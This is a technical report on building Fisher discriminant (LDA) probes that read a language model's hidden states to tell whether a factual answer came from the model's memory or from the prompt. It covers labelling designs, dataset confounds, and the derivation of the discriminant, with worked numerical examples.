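# Fisher discriminant (LDA) probes for detecting whether a language model answers from memory or from context

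## Knowledge source, hidden states and linear probes

A large language model can answer a factual question from its weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, or from the text of the prompt. Suppose a prompt states that Nintendo has its headquarters in Osaka and then asks for the city. The headquarters are actually in Kyoto, and training data mention this often enough for the model to have learned it. An answer of "Kyoto" came from memory, and an answer of "Osaka" came from the prompt. A Fisher discriminant probe is a small classifier that tries to distinguish the two cases using the numbers computed inside the model, without relying on the model's output.

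*Parametric knowledge*, or memory, is what a model can produce from its weights with no help from the prompt. *Contextual knowledge*, or context, is what it takes from text in the prompt, whether a user or a search system put it there. The *knowledge source* of an answer is whichever of the two it mainly came from. Longer answers can mix the two. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, gave nine models sets of true sentences about a topic and asked for a description. With larger sets, about 70% of the sentences in the responses followed from the supplied text, and the models added the rest. For instance, given a few sentences about the Boeing 717, GPT-4o repeated them and added that the aircraft can carry up to 117 passengers, which was not in the prompt. Most knowledge-source probes deal with short factual answers,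 such as the name of a city, which come much closer to having a single source.

Small changes in the wording or tone of the context can change whether a model answers from context or memory. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, asked a model for the capital of Sweden while varying one sentence of context. "In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Sweden" produced the answer Milan, with probability 0.95. "Milan has been the capital since 1634" produced Stockholm, at 0.51. "Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634" produced Milan again, at 0.98, even though that sentence has nothing to do with capitals. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B false claims about colors. It followed the context on 90% of prompts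 when the claims were presented as definite fact (grass is "definitely purple"), but on only 14% when the same claims were presented as unverified rumor.

Recent commercial models strongly favor the prompt over their own knowledge, but not under all conditions. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a single contradicting document 99.1% of the time, and 85.1% of the time if it had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. When told to use their own knowledge, the five models tested followed the document in 6% to 71% of cases. So we can't tell from the prompt alone whether a model answered from memory or from context.

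### Why a user would want to know

The practical interest comes mostly from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. An airline might use one so that its chatbot answers from the current fare rules rather than from what the model learned in training. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) start from the case of Air Canada, which had to pay a customer after its chatbot stated a bereavement-fare rule that did not exist. They argue that the airline could have checked the answer against the official policy if it had known where the answer came from.

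A model's answer shows whether it came from the retrieved passage or from memory only when the two disagree. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that such conflicts are rare in text that real systems retrieve, and common mainly in synthetic test sets. When the passage and memory agree, for example that the answer is "Kyoto", the model gives the same answer whichever source it uses. A monitor that sees only the output therefore cannot distinguish reading from recall, and the title of *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) refers to this problem.

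Deleting a passage and checking whether the answer changes does not establish whether the model answered from memory or from context. Several methods for attributing answers to passages work roughly this way, by disturbing the context and measuring how the response changes. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that when the model already knows the fact, removing the passage changes little, so a passage that fully supports the answer gets the same low score as an irrelevant one. They adapted four such methods to label passages as memory or context and found that the scores could not separate the two.

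A simpler method is to ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Context or Knowledge*, and their results are a good reason to examine hidden states. Their models answered "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, whether the accompanying document supported the answer or was irrelevant, but named the document as the source only when it supported the answer. The researchers then copied the model's internal state over the question and answer from one run into the other, leaving the document and all other text unchanged. The reported source switched to match the copied state in all eligible pairs, across four models. The internal state evidently holds information about the source that is not in the visible text. Afendulev and colleagues say that it may record that a supporting document was available, that the model used it, or both. A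 probe trained on such runs would have the same ambiguity.

### Source, truth, knowing and conflict

Researchers have probed language models for several properties that are easy to mistake for knowledge source. The Nintendo example shows how they differ. In this table, "known" means that the model's memory holds the correct city.

| Prompt states | Memory holds | Answer | Source | True? | Known? | Conflict? |
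|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka | Kyoto | Kyoto | memory | yes | yes | yes |
| Osaka | Kyoto | Osaka | context | no | yes | yes |
| Kyoto | Kyoto | Kyoto | unclear from the text | yes | yes | no |
| Kyoto | nothing | Kyoto | context | yes | no | no |
| nothing | Osaka | Osaka | memory | no | no | no |

An answer's truth and its source are separate properties, though they correlate in practice. An answer from memory counts as a memory answer even if the memory is wrong, as in the last row, and context can also be right or wrong. Brink and colleagues found that models erred up to about 70% more often when they followed a misleading passage, and about 30% more often when they fell back on memory although the passage had what they needed. Models still made many errors when they used the right source. Much of the evidence on Fisher discriminants comes from probes for truth or for hallucination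 (fluent output that is false or has no support), and a good score on either task does not show that a probe can detect an answer's source.

Whether a model knows a fact depends on what its weights contain, not on which source it uses to answer. *LUMOS* (2026) measures knowledge by pairing each question with a correct and an incorrect answer, training a classifier on the model's internal state to tell them apart, and averaging the scores that the correct answers receive. *KA2L* (2026) sorts questions into "known" and "unknown" with a small neural network that also takes internal states as input. Either method could establish that a model knows Nintendo's home city, but not whether the model used that knowledge when given a document. The second row of the table shows a case where it did not.

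A *knowledge conflict* is a case where the prompt states something that contradicts what the model would answer from memory. It exists before the model answers and leaves the outcome open: the first two rows share a conflict and differ in source. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, kept the two questions apart by training two sets of probes. One set distinguished prompts whose evidence contradicted the model's memory from prompts whose evidence supported it. The other looked only at contradictory prompts and predicted which answer the model would give. (Augenstein also describes *intra-memory* conflict, where the training data themselves disagreed about a fact. That is a different problem, since both candidate answers then sit in the weights.)

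### Layers, token positions and hidden states

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which several of these studies use, *d* is 4,096. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers* (32 in this model). In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes the result for each token separately. Both steps add their output to the token's existing vector, so the vector is a running total, called the *residual stream*.

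A *hidden state* is the vector that the model holds for one token after one layer. Zhao and colleagues write it as **h**, indexed by the *token position* *i*, which is the token's place in the sequence, and the layer *l*. In a 32-layer model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers each, a 20-token prompt yields 640 hidden states. A typical probe takes one of these vectors as input.

A probe's accuracy depends on the token position and layer of the hidden state it reads. In the models discussed here, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in the Nintendo prompt the state at "Osaka" cannot reflect the question that comes after it. The state at the last token can reflect the whole prompt, and after the final layer the model uses it to predict the first token of the answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore probe the last position, and *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in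 Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) takes its measurements there for the same reason. The layer matters just as much. In Llama3-8B, the conflict probes of Zhao and colleagues did no better than chance in the early layers, began to work around the 8th and peaked at the 14th. The probes for source peaked slightly later, at the 16th, and the researchers suggest that the model detects a conflict before it selects a source.

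### Linear probes and the Fisher discriminant

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and leaves the model unchanged. A linear probe is about the simplest kind. It multiplies each of the *d* numbers in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. With three numbers in place of 4,096, a hidden state of (2, −1, 0.5) and weights of (0.4, 0.1, −0.6) give 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the threshold is 0.2, the probe labels this answer "memory". Fitting the probe means choosing the weights from examples whose source is already known. If such a simple rule works on new examples, information about the source must be fairly easy to extract from the hidden state. The model still may not use that information when it picks an answer, and Shih and colleagues study this gap in their experiments.

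The Fisher discriminant, also called linear discriminant analysis (LDA), is one way to choose a linear probe's weights. It takes the difference between the average hidden state for memory answers and the average for context answers, then discounts directions in which hidden states vary a lot among answers of the same kind. The usual measure of how well the scores separate the two classes is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random memory example scores higher than a random context example. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

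In this report, memory is the positive class (*y* = 1) and context the negative class (*y* = 0), so a high score means "probably from memory". The choice is arbitrary but has to stay fixed, because swapping the classes turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1. Brink and colleagues use the same orientation, with a probe that outputs the probability that an answer came from memory. The directions that Afendulev and colleagues computed point toward context, so anyone comparing the two has to flip one of them.

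Published knowledge-source probes mostly use logistic regression, which adjusts the weights step by step until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. Examples include the probes of Brink and colleagues and those in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet and colleagues, 2024). No published study appears to have fitted LDA to knowledge source. The nearest relative may be a probe by Yu and colleagues, who scored documents along the plain difference between two class averages and reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98 on three models. But their probe separated documents that had been in the training data from documents that had not, and training on a document makes recall possible without showing that the model recalled any particular answer.

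LDA is still a natural thing to try because its weights come from a formula rather than an iterative search, and it needs little tuning. The main setting is *shrinkage*, which pulls the estimate of within-class variation toward a simpler one. A standard method computes the amount of shrinkage from the data, and *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) uses this version to tell human from model-written text by a model's internal states. Krukowski (2025), in *ROC curves for LDA classifiers*, derives an exact formula for the area under LDA's ROC curve (AUROC). The stronger reason to try LDA is that no other score achieves a higher AUROC if both classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same spread and differ only in their averages (*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, 2026).

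Under the same assumptions, though, logistic regression finds the same direction given enough data, so LDA's advantages are convenience and transparency more than higher achievable accuracy. Real hidden states may also not meet those assumptions. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), LDA with shrinkage reached an average AUROC of 0.920 at detecting hallucinations, which closed most, but not all, of the gap between a plain difference of averages and logistic regression. LDA also has to estimate from labeled examples how every pair of the *d* numbers varies together, which for Llama-3.1-8B means about 8.4 million separate quantities.

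## Labelling answers as coming from memory or from context

A Fisher discriminant is calculated only from the model's activations and the group label given to each example. If the answers labelled as coming from memory also concern more famous people or follow shorter prompts, the direction will reflect those differences too. What the probe measures therefore depends on how the researcher sorted the examples, and researchers can't sort them by their true source because they can't observe it directly.

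Researchers label answers in two main ways. In a *conflict design*, the prompt contradicts a fact the model can recall, and the label records whether the answer matches the model's memory or the prompt. In a *single-source design*, the researcher writes each prompt so that only memory or only context could supply the answer. Both designs require first testing what the model can answer from memory.

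### Testing what the model knows

The simplest test is to ask the question without any passage. Tighidet and colleagues, in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, did this once per fact. They added a short description of the kind of answer they wanted and one worked example, because a prompt like "Napoleon passed away in" could call for either a place or a year. They counted whatever the model produced as its memory, whether or not it was true. Zhao and colleagues also asked without evidence, but showed the model three sample questions and answers to fix the format. They kept the same samples when they added evidence, so the samples could not explain any difference between the two conditions.

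A model may fail to recall a name it knows because of how the prompt is worded, so Brink and colleagues tried three formats for each name. For King Henry III in a passage about the Battle of Evesham, the model saw a dialogue in which Alice has forgotten who was king and Bob remembers, then a plain question, then the passage itself, cut off just before the name. They counted the name as known if the model produced it in at least one format.

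This rule deliberately errs toward counting a name as known, because the opposite mistake is harder to notice. A lucky guess can put an unfamiliar name into the known group, but the model will probably fail to produce that name later, and the researcher can see the failure. If the test misses a name the model does know, the name goes into the context class, even though the answer could have come from either source. Brink and colleagues also mention a stricter definition from earlier work, under which a model knows a fact only if it reproduces the fact consistently across paraphrases. Names that pass some wordings and fail others are known by one definition and unknown by the other, so it is probably safest to leave them out.

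Afendulev and colleagues put a neutral sentence, such as one about snow on the hills, where the document would normally go. They counted a fact as known if the reply contained the true value and not the false one they planned to use later. The filler sentence is sensible because even an irrelevant passage can disturb recall. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which six models abandoned a known answer in over 60% of cases when context preceded the question, whether or not the context was relevant. A model that recalls a fact when given no context may therefore fail to recall it in the prompts used for the probe.

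The results apply only to the model tested, so each new model needs its own tests. When Brink and colleagues added Qwen2.5-7B to their study, they paid $2.33 for the model that rewrote the passages, and they estimated that the computing took at most about ten hours on one graphics processor.

### The conflict design

Tighidet and colleagues took their facts from ParaRel, a collection of triplets that each consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Nintendo, "located in" and Kyoto. They worked in four steps:

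1. Ask the model to complete "The headquarter of Nintendo is located in" and record its answer, here Kyoto, as its memory.
2. Rank the other objects that occur with this relation by how likely the model is to produce them, and take the three least likely. Lyon might qualify. Osaka probably would not, since a model may well associate it with Nintendo.
3. Put the false statement in front of the same unfinished sentence: "The headquarter of Nintendo is located in Lyon. The headquarter of Nintendo is located in".
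4. Label the example "memory" if the model continues with Kyoto and "context" if it continues with Lyon. Discard everything else.

They also removed facts whose subject reveals the object, such as the location of Princeton University Press. About 3,600 of the 5,313 facts remained, which yielded about 10,000 false statements. The models repeated the false statement much more often than they answered from memory, so the researchers dropped context examples at random until the classes were equal, leaving roughly 2,000 prompts per model.

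The probe was a linear classifier, not LDA, and its inputs were the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps inside each layer rather than the residual stream. Tighidet and colleagues sorted the relations into eight groups by theme, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth, and kept similar subjects and objects from appearing in both the training and test sets. A probe that had only learned that questions about religion tend to be answered from memory would gain nothing from this when tested on geography. The best accuracy was 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. It came from the small model Pythia-1.4B at layer 15, at the last token of the relation in the unfinished sentence (the "in" of "located in").

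As a control, Tighidet and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the first token of the prompt. The model's state at that token cannot reflect the conflict, which comes later, and the probe's accuracy was about 50%. But this control does not rule out every influence of the subject. In "The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is headquartered in Lyon", for example, the first token is "The", which carries no information about the subject either. Tighidet and colleagues also counted how often each subject occurs in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Subjects for which the model answered from memory were significantly more frequent than those for which it answered from context. Once the model has read the whole name, a probe could therefore score above chance just by detecting how familiar the name is.

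The 87% figure is also the highest among many combinations of model, layer and token. In some cases, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of up to 11 points depending on which context examples the researchers dropped. The average across relation groups weights each group by its size, so it mostly reflects the geographic group, which has 2,815 facts compared with 13 for musical instruments.

An answer is labelled "memory" if the model read a blatant falsehood and answered as it had before, and "context" if it repeated the falsehood. Every prompt contains a conflict, so the two classes differ in how the model resolved it. Brink and colleagues argue that such labels mix the source of an answer with the resolution of a conflict. Their objection to the design seems right to me, whatever the probe turns out to have learned.

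When the passage in a prompt agrees with the model's memory, the model does not have to choose between them. Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover such cases.

The labels also correlate with whether the answer is true. The model finds the planted object very unlikely, so context answers are almost always false, while most memory answers are true. A probe for truth could therefore do well on these prompts. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), which reuses the prompts and labels, describes the repeated sentence as a way to trigger *induction*, a mechanism by which models copy whatever followed the same words earlier. A "context" label may therefore show only that the model copied a word, not that it read a passage and found the answer in it.

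Step 4 also loses some information. When asked about Harney County after a statement that its capital city is in Taiwan, Llama3-8B answered "Burns", which is the actual county seat and was not in the prompt. But the model had answered "Oregon" in step 1, so the example matched neither label and was discarded. This design counts an answer as memory only if it matches the step 1 answer, which excludes cases where the model recalls something else about the subject.

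### Conflicts in longer passages

NQ-Swap is a conflict dataset with more natural text. It comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), in which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues started with Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with passages that answer them. They selected questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or place, and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type from the dataset. In one altered passage about the First World War, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. The question is worded differently from the passage, so the model cannot answer by continuing a sentence repeated from the passage.

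Automatic replacement makes some of the passages awkward. The researchers graded 80 to 100 examples of each kind by hand and found that the new name fit grammatically in 84% of the swapped passages, while the original name fit in 98% of the unaltered ones. A reader looking for the answer marked the expected words in 82% of the swapped passages and 91% of the originals. The rest of the passage also stays the same, so a swap can put Taiwan in a sentence about 1917 where it does not belong, and the model's activations may reflect the mismatch. A probe trained on such passages could respond to the poor fit.

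Longpre and colleagues sorted the outputs into original answers, substitutes and other answers. Their *memorization ratio* is the share of originals divided by the combined share of originals and substitutes. If a model gives the original 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30%, the ratio is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The ratio excludes the other answers, even though they can be common. Longpre and colleagues' T5 model, trained on Natural Questions, rarely gave the substitute more than half the time and gave the original up to 20% of the time. If a probe is trained only on originals and substitutes, its training data contains none of the other answers, but they will occur when it is used as a monitor.

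They also considered only questions that the model answered correctly when given the unaltered passage. That made sense for models they had trained on the same questions, but a model can pass this test by taking the answer from the passage. Zhao and colleagues, who used NQ-Swap to probe Llama3-8B, avoided this problem by testing memory without a passage.

*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) also uses NQ-Swap to compare prompts. It gives each question four versions: no passage, the original passage, the swapped passage, and an irrelevant passage taken from the next question in the dataset. Each direction is the difference between the averages for two of these versions. Comparing no passage with the swapped passage mixes the effect of having a passage with the effect of a conflict. Comparing the original with the swapped passage keeps a passage in both prompts and varies the conflict.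 Comparing no passage with an irrelevant one varies little except whether there is a passage. These labels describe the prompt, so labelling the source of an answer also requires checking what the model answered.

### The single-source design

Brink and colleagues wanted labels that do not depend on a conflict. Their pipeline, AttriWiki, starts from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. A program finds the names in each passage and removes those that closely resemble the page title. The researchers then use GPT-4o mini to pick up to three of the remaining names, aiming for a mix of famous and obscure ones. What happens to the passage next depends on the results of the three knowledge tests.

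If the model knows the name, GPT-4o mini rewrites the passage to remove every mention of it. If the model does not know the name, GPT-4o mini keeps it and removes a different name, so that passages in both classes are missing a name. GPT-4o mini then adds an unfinished sentence that the original name would complete, such as "The king of England during the battle is called". If the model completes the sentence correctly, it must have recalled the name in the first case and read it in the passage in the second.

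The memory prompts also contain a passage describing the battle and the people in it, which the model needs to work out which name to recall. The claim that only one source is available therefore applies only to the name. That is enough for a probe that reads the model's state at the name, as long as nobody takes the "memory" label to mean that the model ignored the prompt.

The datasets are much larger than the balanced ParaRel sets, and their composition depends on what each model knows:

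| Model | Examples | Memory : context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27,244 | about 5 : 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 26,853 | about 3 : 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24,336 | about 1 : 1 |

Brink and colleagues trained three classifiers. The first applies logistic regression to the last layer, the second applies it to a learned weighted average of all layers, and the third feeds such an average into a small neural network. None of them uses LDA. The researchers report *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. F1 combines the share of a class that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. With balanced classes, random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.5.

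Averaging over layers raised macro-F1 by 7 to 11 points over the last layer alone, and the neural network added only about one more point. The best scores, 0.95 to 0.96, came from the last token of the name. Scores at the first generated token were slightly lower but still above 0.90. The training and test passages came from different Wikipedia articles.

The same probes, without retraining, also did well on two outside datasets. For Llama, accuracy was 0.977 on SQuAD and 0.955 on WebQuestions. SQuAD questions come with a passage containing the answer, and the researchers had removed those the model could answer without it. WebQuestions has no passages. But each dataset holds only one class, so a probe that always chose "context" would score 1.0 on SQuAD, and a rule that chose "context" whenever the prompt included a passage, and "memory" otherwise, would score 1.0 on both. These accuracies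 show that the probe's threshold carries over to new questions, but they are little evidence of whether it can distinguish memory from context when the prompts look alike.

The ParaRel prompts are a better test, because they contain both classes in the same format. Brink and colleagues ran their layer-averaging probe on them and compared it with the best single-layer probe built by the method of Tighidet and colleagues:

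| Model | Conflict-trained probe (macro-F1) | AttriWiki probe (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.640 | 0.771 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.745 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.757 | 0.793 |

A probe trained without conflicts outperformed probes trained on them, and Brink and colleagues conclude that conflict-free training may be preferable. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, though. The AttriWiki probe also averages over layers, and it uses the first generated token, whereas the other probe uses the last token of the prompt. Once the model has generated "Lyon", its hidden state can reflect that the same word appeared a few tokens earlier, which in these prompts is enough to identify context as the source. Some of the AttriWiki probe's advantage may therefore come from using a token one position later.

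The results also vary by topic. On Qwen, the AttriWiki probe scored 0.812 on geographic relations but only 0.633 on corporate ones, where the conflict-trained probe reached 0.762. Brink and colleagues attribute the low corporate score to their Wikipedia data, which contains almost no facts about product ownership.

### What the AttriWiki probe responds to

In AttriWiki, the name in every memory example is familiar to the model and absent from the prompt, while the name in every context example is unfamiliar and present in the prompt. The answer's source therefore always coincides with the name's familiarity and with whether it appears in the prompt. A probe could reach 0.96 by detecting any one of these three properties, and AttriWiki scores cannot show which one it detects.

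Brink and colleagues first checked whether the wording of the passages reveals the class. Classifiers that saw only the text, not the model's internal state, reached F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.68. Words such as "born in" and "towns" were more common in context passages, and "countries" and "nationalities" in memory passages. The wording therefore explains part of the signal, but well short of all of it. This test cannot detect the visibility problem, however. The language model can check whether the name it is about to produce is in the passage, but a classifier that counts words has no access to that name.

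Three further tests on altered SQuAD prompts address this more directly. The first paired questions the model could answer from memory with unrelated passages. The second used passages that contained the correct answer word for word but were about something else (*decoys*). In the third, the model knew the answer and the passage also gave it. The table is based on the assumption that the model also knows the answers to the decoy questions.

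| Prompts | Fact known? | Answer in prompt? | Passage supports it? | Labels from the linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriWiki, memory class | yes | no | no | mostly memory |
| AttriWiki, context class | no | yes | yes | mostly context |
| Irrelevant passage | yes | normally no | no | 92% memory |
| Decoy passage | yes | yes | no | 72.4% memory |
| Both sources available | yes | yes | yes | 87.1% context |

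The irrelevant passages show that the probe doesn't simply detect whether a passage is present. If it detected only familiarity, it would also label the last row "memory", but it labels that row "context". If it detected only whether the answer is in the prompt, it would label the decoys "context", but it labels most of them "memory". The decoys and the last row match in familiarity and in whether the answer is in the prompt, yet the probe labels them very differently. This difference is better evidence for the linear probe than any of its scores on SQuAD or WebQuestions.

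Visibility has some influence, judging by the drop from 92% to 72.4%. It affected the neural network much more. That classifier scored only 54.1% on the decoys, and Brink and colleagues suspect it had learned to look for repeated names. They ran the decoy comparison on Llama-3.1-8B and did not verify that every decoy passage was irrelevant. The model may also have sometimes copied the answer from the decoy, in which case "context" was the right label.

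The last row has no right answer. Brink and colleagues take the 87.1% to mean that the models default to context when both sources suffice. But the probe could equally be detecting only whether the passage supports the answer, which would fit every row of the table. Such a probe would produce much the same pattern whether or not the model had used the passage.

### Holding the question and the answer fixed

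Afendulev and colleagues built a dataset that removes several of these differences at once. It has 155 candidate facts in eight relations, such as capitals and chemical symbols, each with seven one-sentence documents of equal length in tokens. One document states the fact, and the others contradict it, give a true fact about something else, or contain no relevant fact. If the model answers, for example, "Paris" with both the supporting document and an irrelevant one, the two runs match in familiarity, wording, answer and length.

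However, the supporting document contains the word "Paris" and the irrelevant one doesn't. A decoy sentence that mentions Paris without calling it the capital would control for this difference. Even then, it would be unclear whether the model used the evidence or merely had it available.

To get closer to practical use, Afendulev and colleagues also kept the document the same and changed only the instruction. In one example, the document says that the capital of France is Tokyo. One instruction tells the model to rely on a relevant document even against its own knowledge, and the other warns that the document may be wrong. They kept only the facts for which the model gave the document's answer (Tokyo) under the first instruction and the remembered answer (Paris) under the second, and for which it answered from memory under both instructions when the document was irrelevant. This left 48.4%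 of the facts for OLMo-3-7B and 77.9% for Qwen3-8B.

The instruction itself also changes the model's internal state, so they subtracted its effect, measured with the irrelevant document:

The calculation takes the model's state when told to trust the Tokyo document and subtracts its state when told to prefer memory with the same document present. It then subtracts the same difference measured with the irrelevant document.

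Averaging this quantity over the facts gives a direction for "context" that does not depend on a change of document. However, the answers now differ, so the direction may partly encode "Tokyo rather than Paris". Afendulev and colleagues say that this comparison does not isolate the use of a source either.

They then measured the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was about 0.57 in both models. Both directions are averages of the *values* that the attention step stores for the answer tokens, not of hidden states. Two random directions with a thousand or more dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so the two sets of labels capture something in common. The labels also differ a good deal, although each set is based on a reasonable definition of "from context" for the same facts in the same model.

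### Answers that draw on both sources

All of these designs assign each answer to either memory or context. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, list five ways the two can interact. Memory and context can agree (*supportive*), each supply part of the answer (*complementary*), or contradict each other (*conflicting*). The context can also be *irrelevant*, or both sources can point to the same answer while the model gives a different one (*knowledge suppression*).

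They also prove that a single direction cannot measure the two contributions separately when both are present. Suppose a hidden state contains an amount *p* of a memory direction and an amount *c* of a context direction, and a linear probe gives the score *p* − *c*. An answer with *p* = 1 and *c* = 0.5 scores 0.5, and so does an answer with *p* = 4 and *c* = 3.5, although the second used both sources much more heavily. Infinitely many other pairs give the same score, and changing the probe's weights doesn't remove the problem. Two-class LDA has the same limitation because it produces only one direction.

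Islam and colleagues use two perpendicular directions instead. They gave the model the same question and passage with an instruction to follow only the passage, only its own knowledge, or both. They then learned one direction along which replacing part of the hidden state leads the model to give the passage's answer, and another that leads it to give the answer from memory. When the two sources agreed, the models' states lay closer to the memory direction as they approached the final answer. Brink and colleagues' probe classified 87.1% of such cases as context. The two results may not contradict each other, since the studies used different tasks and only some of the same models, but no label exists that could show which is right.

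Supportive answers should stay out of the training data for a two-class probe, since any label for them would be a guess. They are still worth scoring after training, because they are common in real retrieval systems and users of a monitor should know how it scores them. Complementary answers usually contain several pieces of information, and researchers can often label each name or statement separately.

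### A checklist for building a label set

1. Write down the labelling rule in terms of what anyone can observe, for example: "The prompt states a false city, and the model gives the city it gave without the prompt." Use this sentence, not the word "memory", when deciding what a score means.
2. Test each fact on the model that the probe will read, in several wordings, with neutral text in place of the passage. Leave out facts that pass only some of the tests.
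3. Give both classes the same format, instructions and approximate length, and include a passage in both.
4. Draw planted answers from the same category as the true one, and vary how plausible they are. Remove questions that give away their own answer.
5. Accept aliases when matching outputs to labels ("Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter"), and report how many answers matched neither source.
6. Compare how often the subjects of the two classes occur in a large body of text. If they differ much, match them before fitting the probe.
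7. Break the link between familiarity and visibility. Known facts should appear with irrelevant passages, with decoys, and with contradicting passages that the model follows. In every case, check that the model gave the answer that the label implies.
8. If one class is much smaller and the other needs trimming, repeat the trimming with several random seeds and report the spread.
9. Train a classifier on the text alone. Add a simple rule that checks whether the model's answer appears in the prompt, since word counts cannot detect this.
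10. Keep answers that both sources support in a separate group. Report the distribution of their scores, and do not compute an accuracy for them.
11. Split mixed answers into single names or statements, label the ones whose source is clear, and set the others aside.

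## Fitting the Fisher discriminant

Once the examples have labels, the researcher records one hidden state for each, always at the same layer and token position. The probe's score is wᵀh, where h is the hidden state and w is the probe's weight vector.

The Fisher discriminant is w = Σ⁻¹δ. Here δ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the average hidden state of the memory examples minus that of the context examples, and Σ is the d × d within-class covariance matrix. Among examples of the same class, the diagonal of Σ gives the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries give the covariances between pairs of coordinates.

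### Fisher's criterion

For any w, the average score of the memory examples exceeds that of the context examples by wᵀδ, and the scores within a class have variance wᵀΣw. Fisher's criterion compares the two:

J(w) = (wᵀδ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The numerator is the between-class variance of the scores, up to a constant, and the denominator is the within-class variance. Doubling w leaves J unchanged, so only the direction of w matters. Setting the derivative of J to zero gives

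(wᵀΣw) δ = (wᵀδ) Σw

Both brackets are scalars, so Σw is a multiple of δ, and w is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. The maximum value of J is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. This argument does not require the hidden states to follow a particular distribution.

### Two Gaussians with the same covariance

Now suppose that each class does follow a Gaussian distribution, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and a shared covariance Σ. Let π₁ and π₀ be the proportions of memory and context answers. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that h belongs to a memory answer are

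−½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₁) + ½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀) + log(π₁/π₀)

Multiplying out the brackets produces the term −½hᵀΣ⁻¹h from the first class and +½hᵀΣ⁻¹h from the second. They cancel because both classes have the same Σ, and what remains is linear in h:

log-odds = wᵀh + b

w = Σ⁻¹δ

b = −½(μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀) + log(π₁/π₀)

The bias b adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the ranking of examples or the AUROC, but it does affect predicted probabilities. If the training classes are equal in size but only one answer in ten comes from memory in use, the last term of b changes from 0 to log(1/9), or about −2.2, while w stays the same.

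*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), a study of how models represent true and false statements, describes the same probe geometrically. The probe first rescales the space so that examples of one class spread equally in every direction, a step called *whitening*. It then projects each example onto the line between the two class averages in the rescaled space.

### An example in two dimensions

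Let δ = (1, 1) and Σ = diag(4, 0.25). Both coordinates differ between the classes by the same amount, but the first is much noisier. For Gaussian classes with this shared covariance,

AUROC = Φ(w·δ / √(2 wᵀΣw))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The section on the AUROC explains the formula.

For the mean difference, w = (1, 1):

- w·δ = 1 + 1 = 2
- wᵀΣw = 1² × 4 + 1² × 0.25 = 4.25
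- AUROC = Φ(2/√8.5) = Φ(0.686) = 0.75

For the Fisher discriminant:

- Σ⁻¹ = diag(1/4, 1/0.25) = diag(0.25, 4), so w = (0.25, 4)
- w·δ = 0.25 + 4 = 4.25
- wᵀΣw = 0.25² × 4 + 4² × 0.25 = 0.25 + 4 = 4.25
- AUROC = Φ(4.25/√8.5) = Φ(1.458) = 0.93

A probe that used only the second coordinate would give Φ(1/√0.5) = 0.92. The mean difference does worse because it gives the noisy first coordinate as much weight as the clean second one.

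The two probes can disagree about a single answer. Suppose the classes are equally frequent, with the context average at (0, 0) and the memory average at (1, 1). For the hidden state (3, 0.2), the mean difference gives a score of 3.2, which is above the midpoint of 1, so it predicts memory. The discriminant gives 0.25 × 3 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.55. Adding the bias of −½ × 4.25 = −2.125 gives log-odds of −0.575, or a 36% probability of memory, so the discriminant predicts context.

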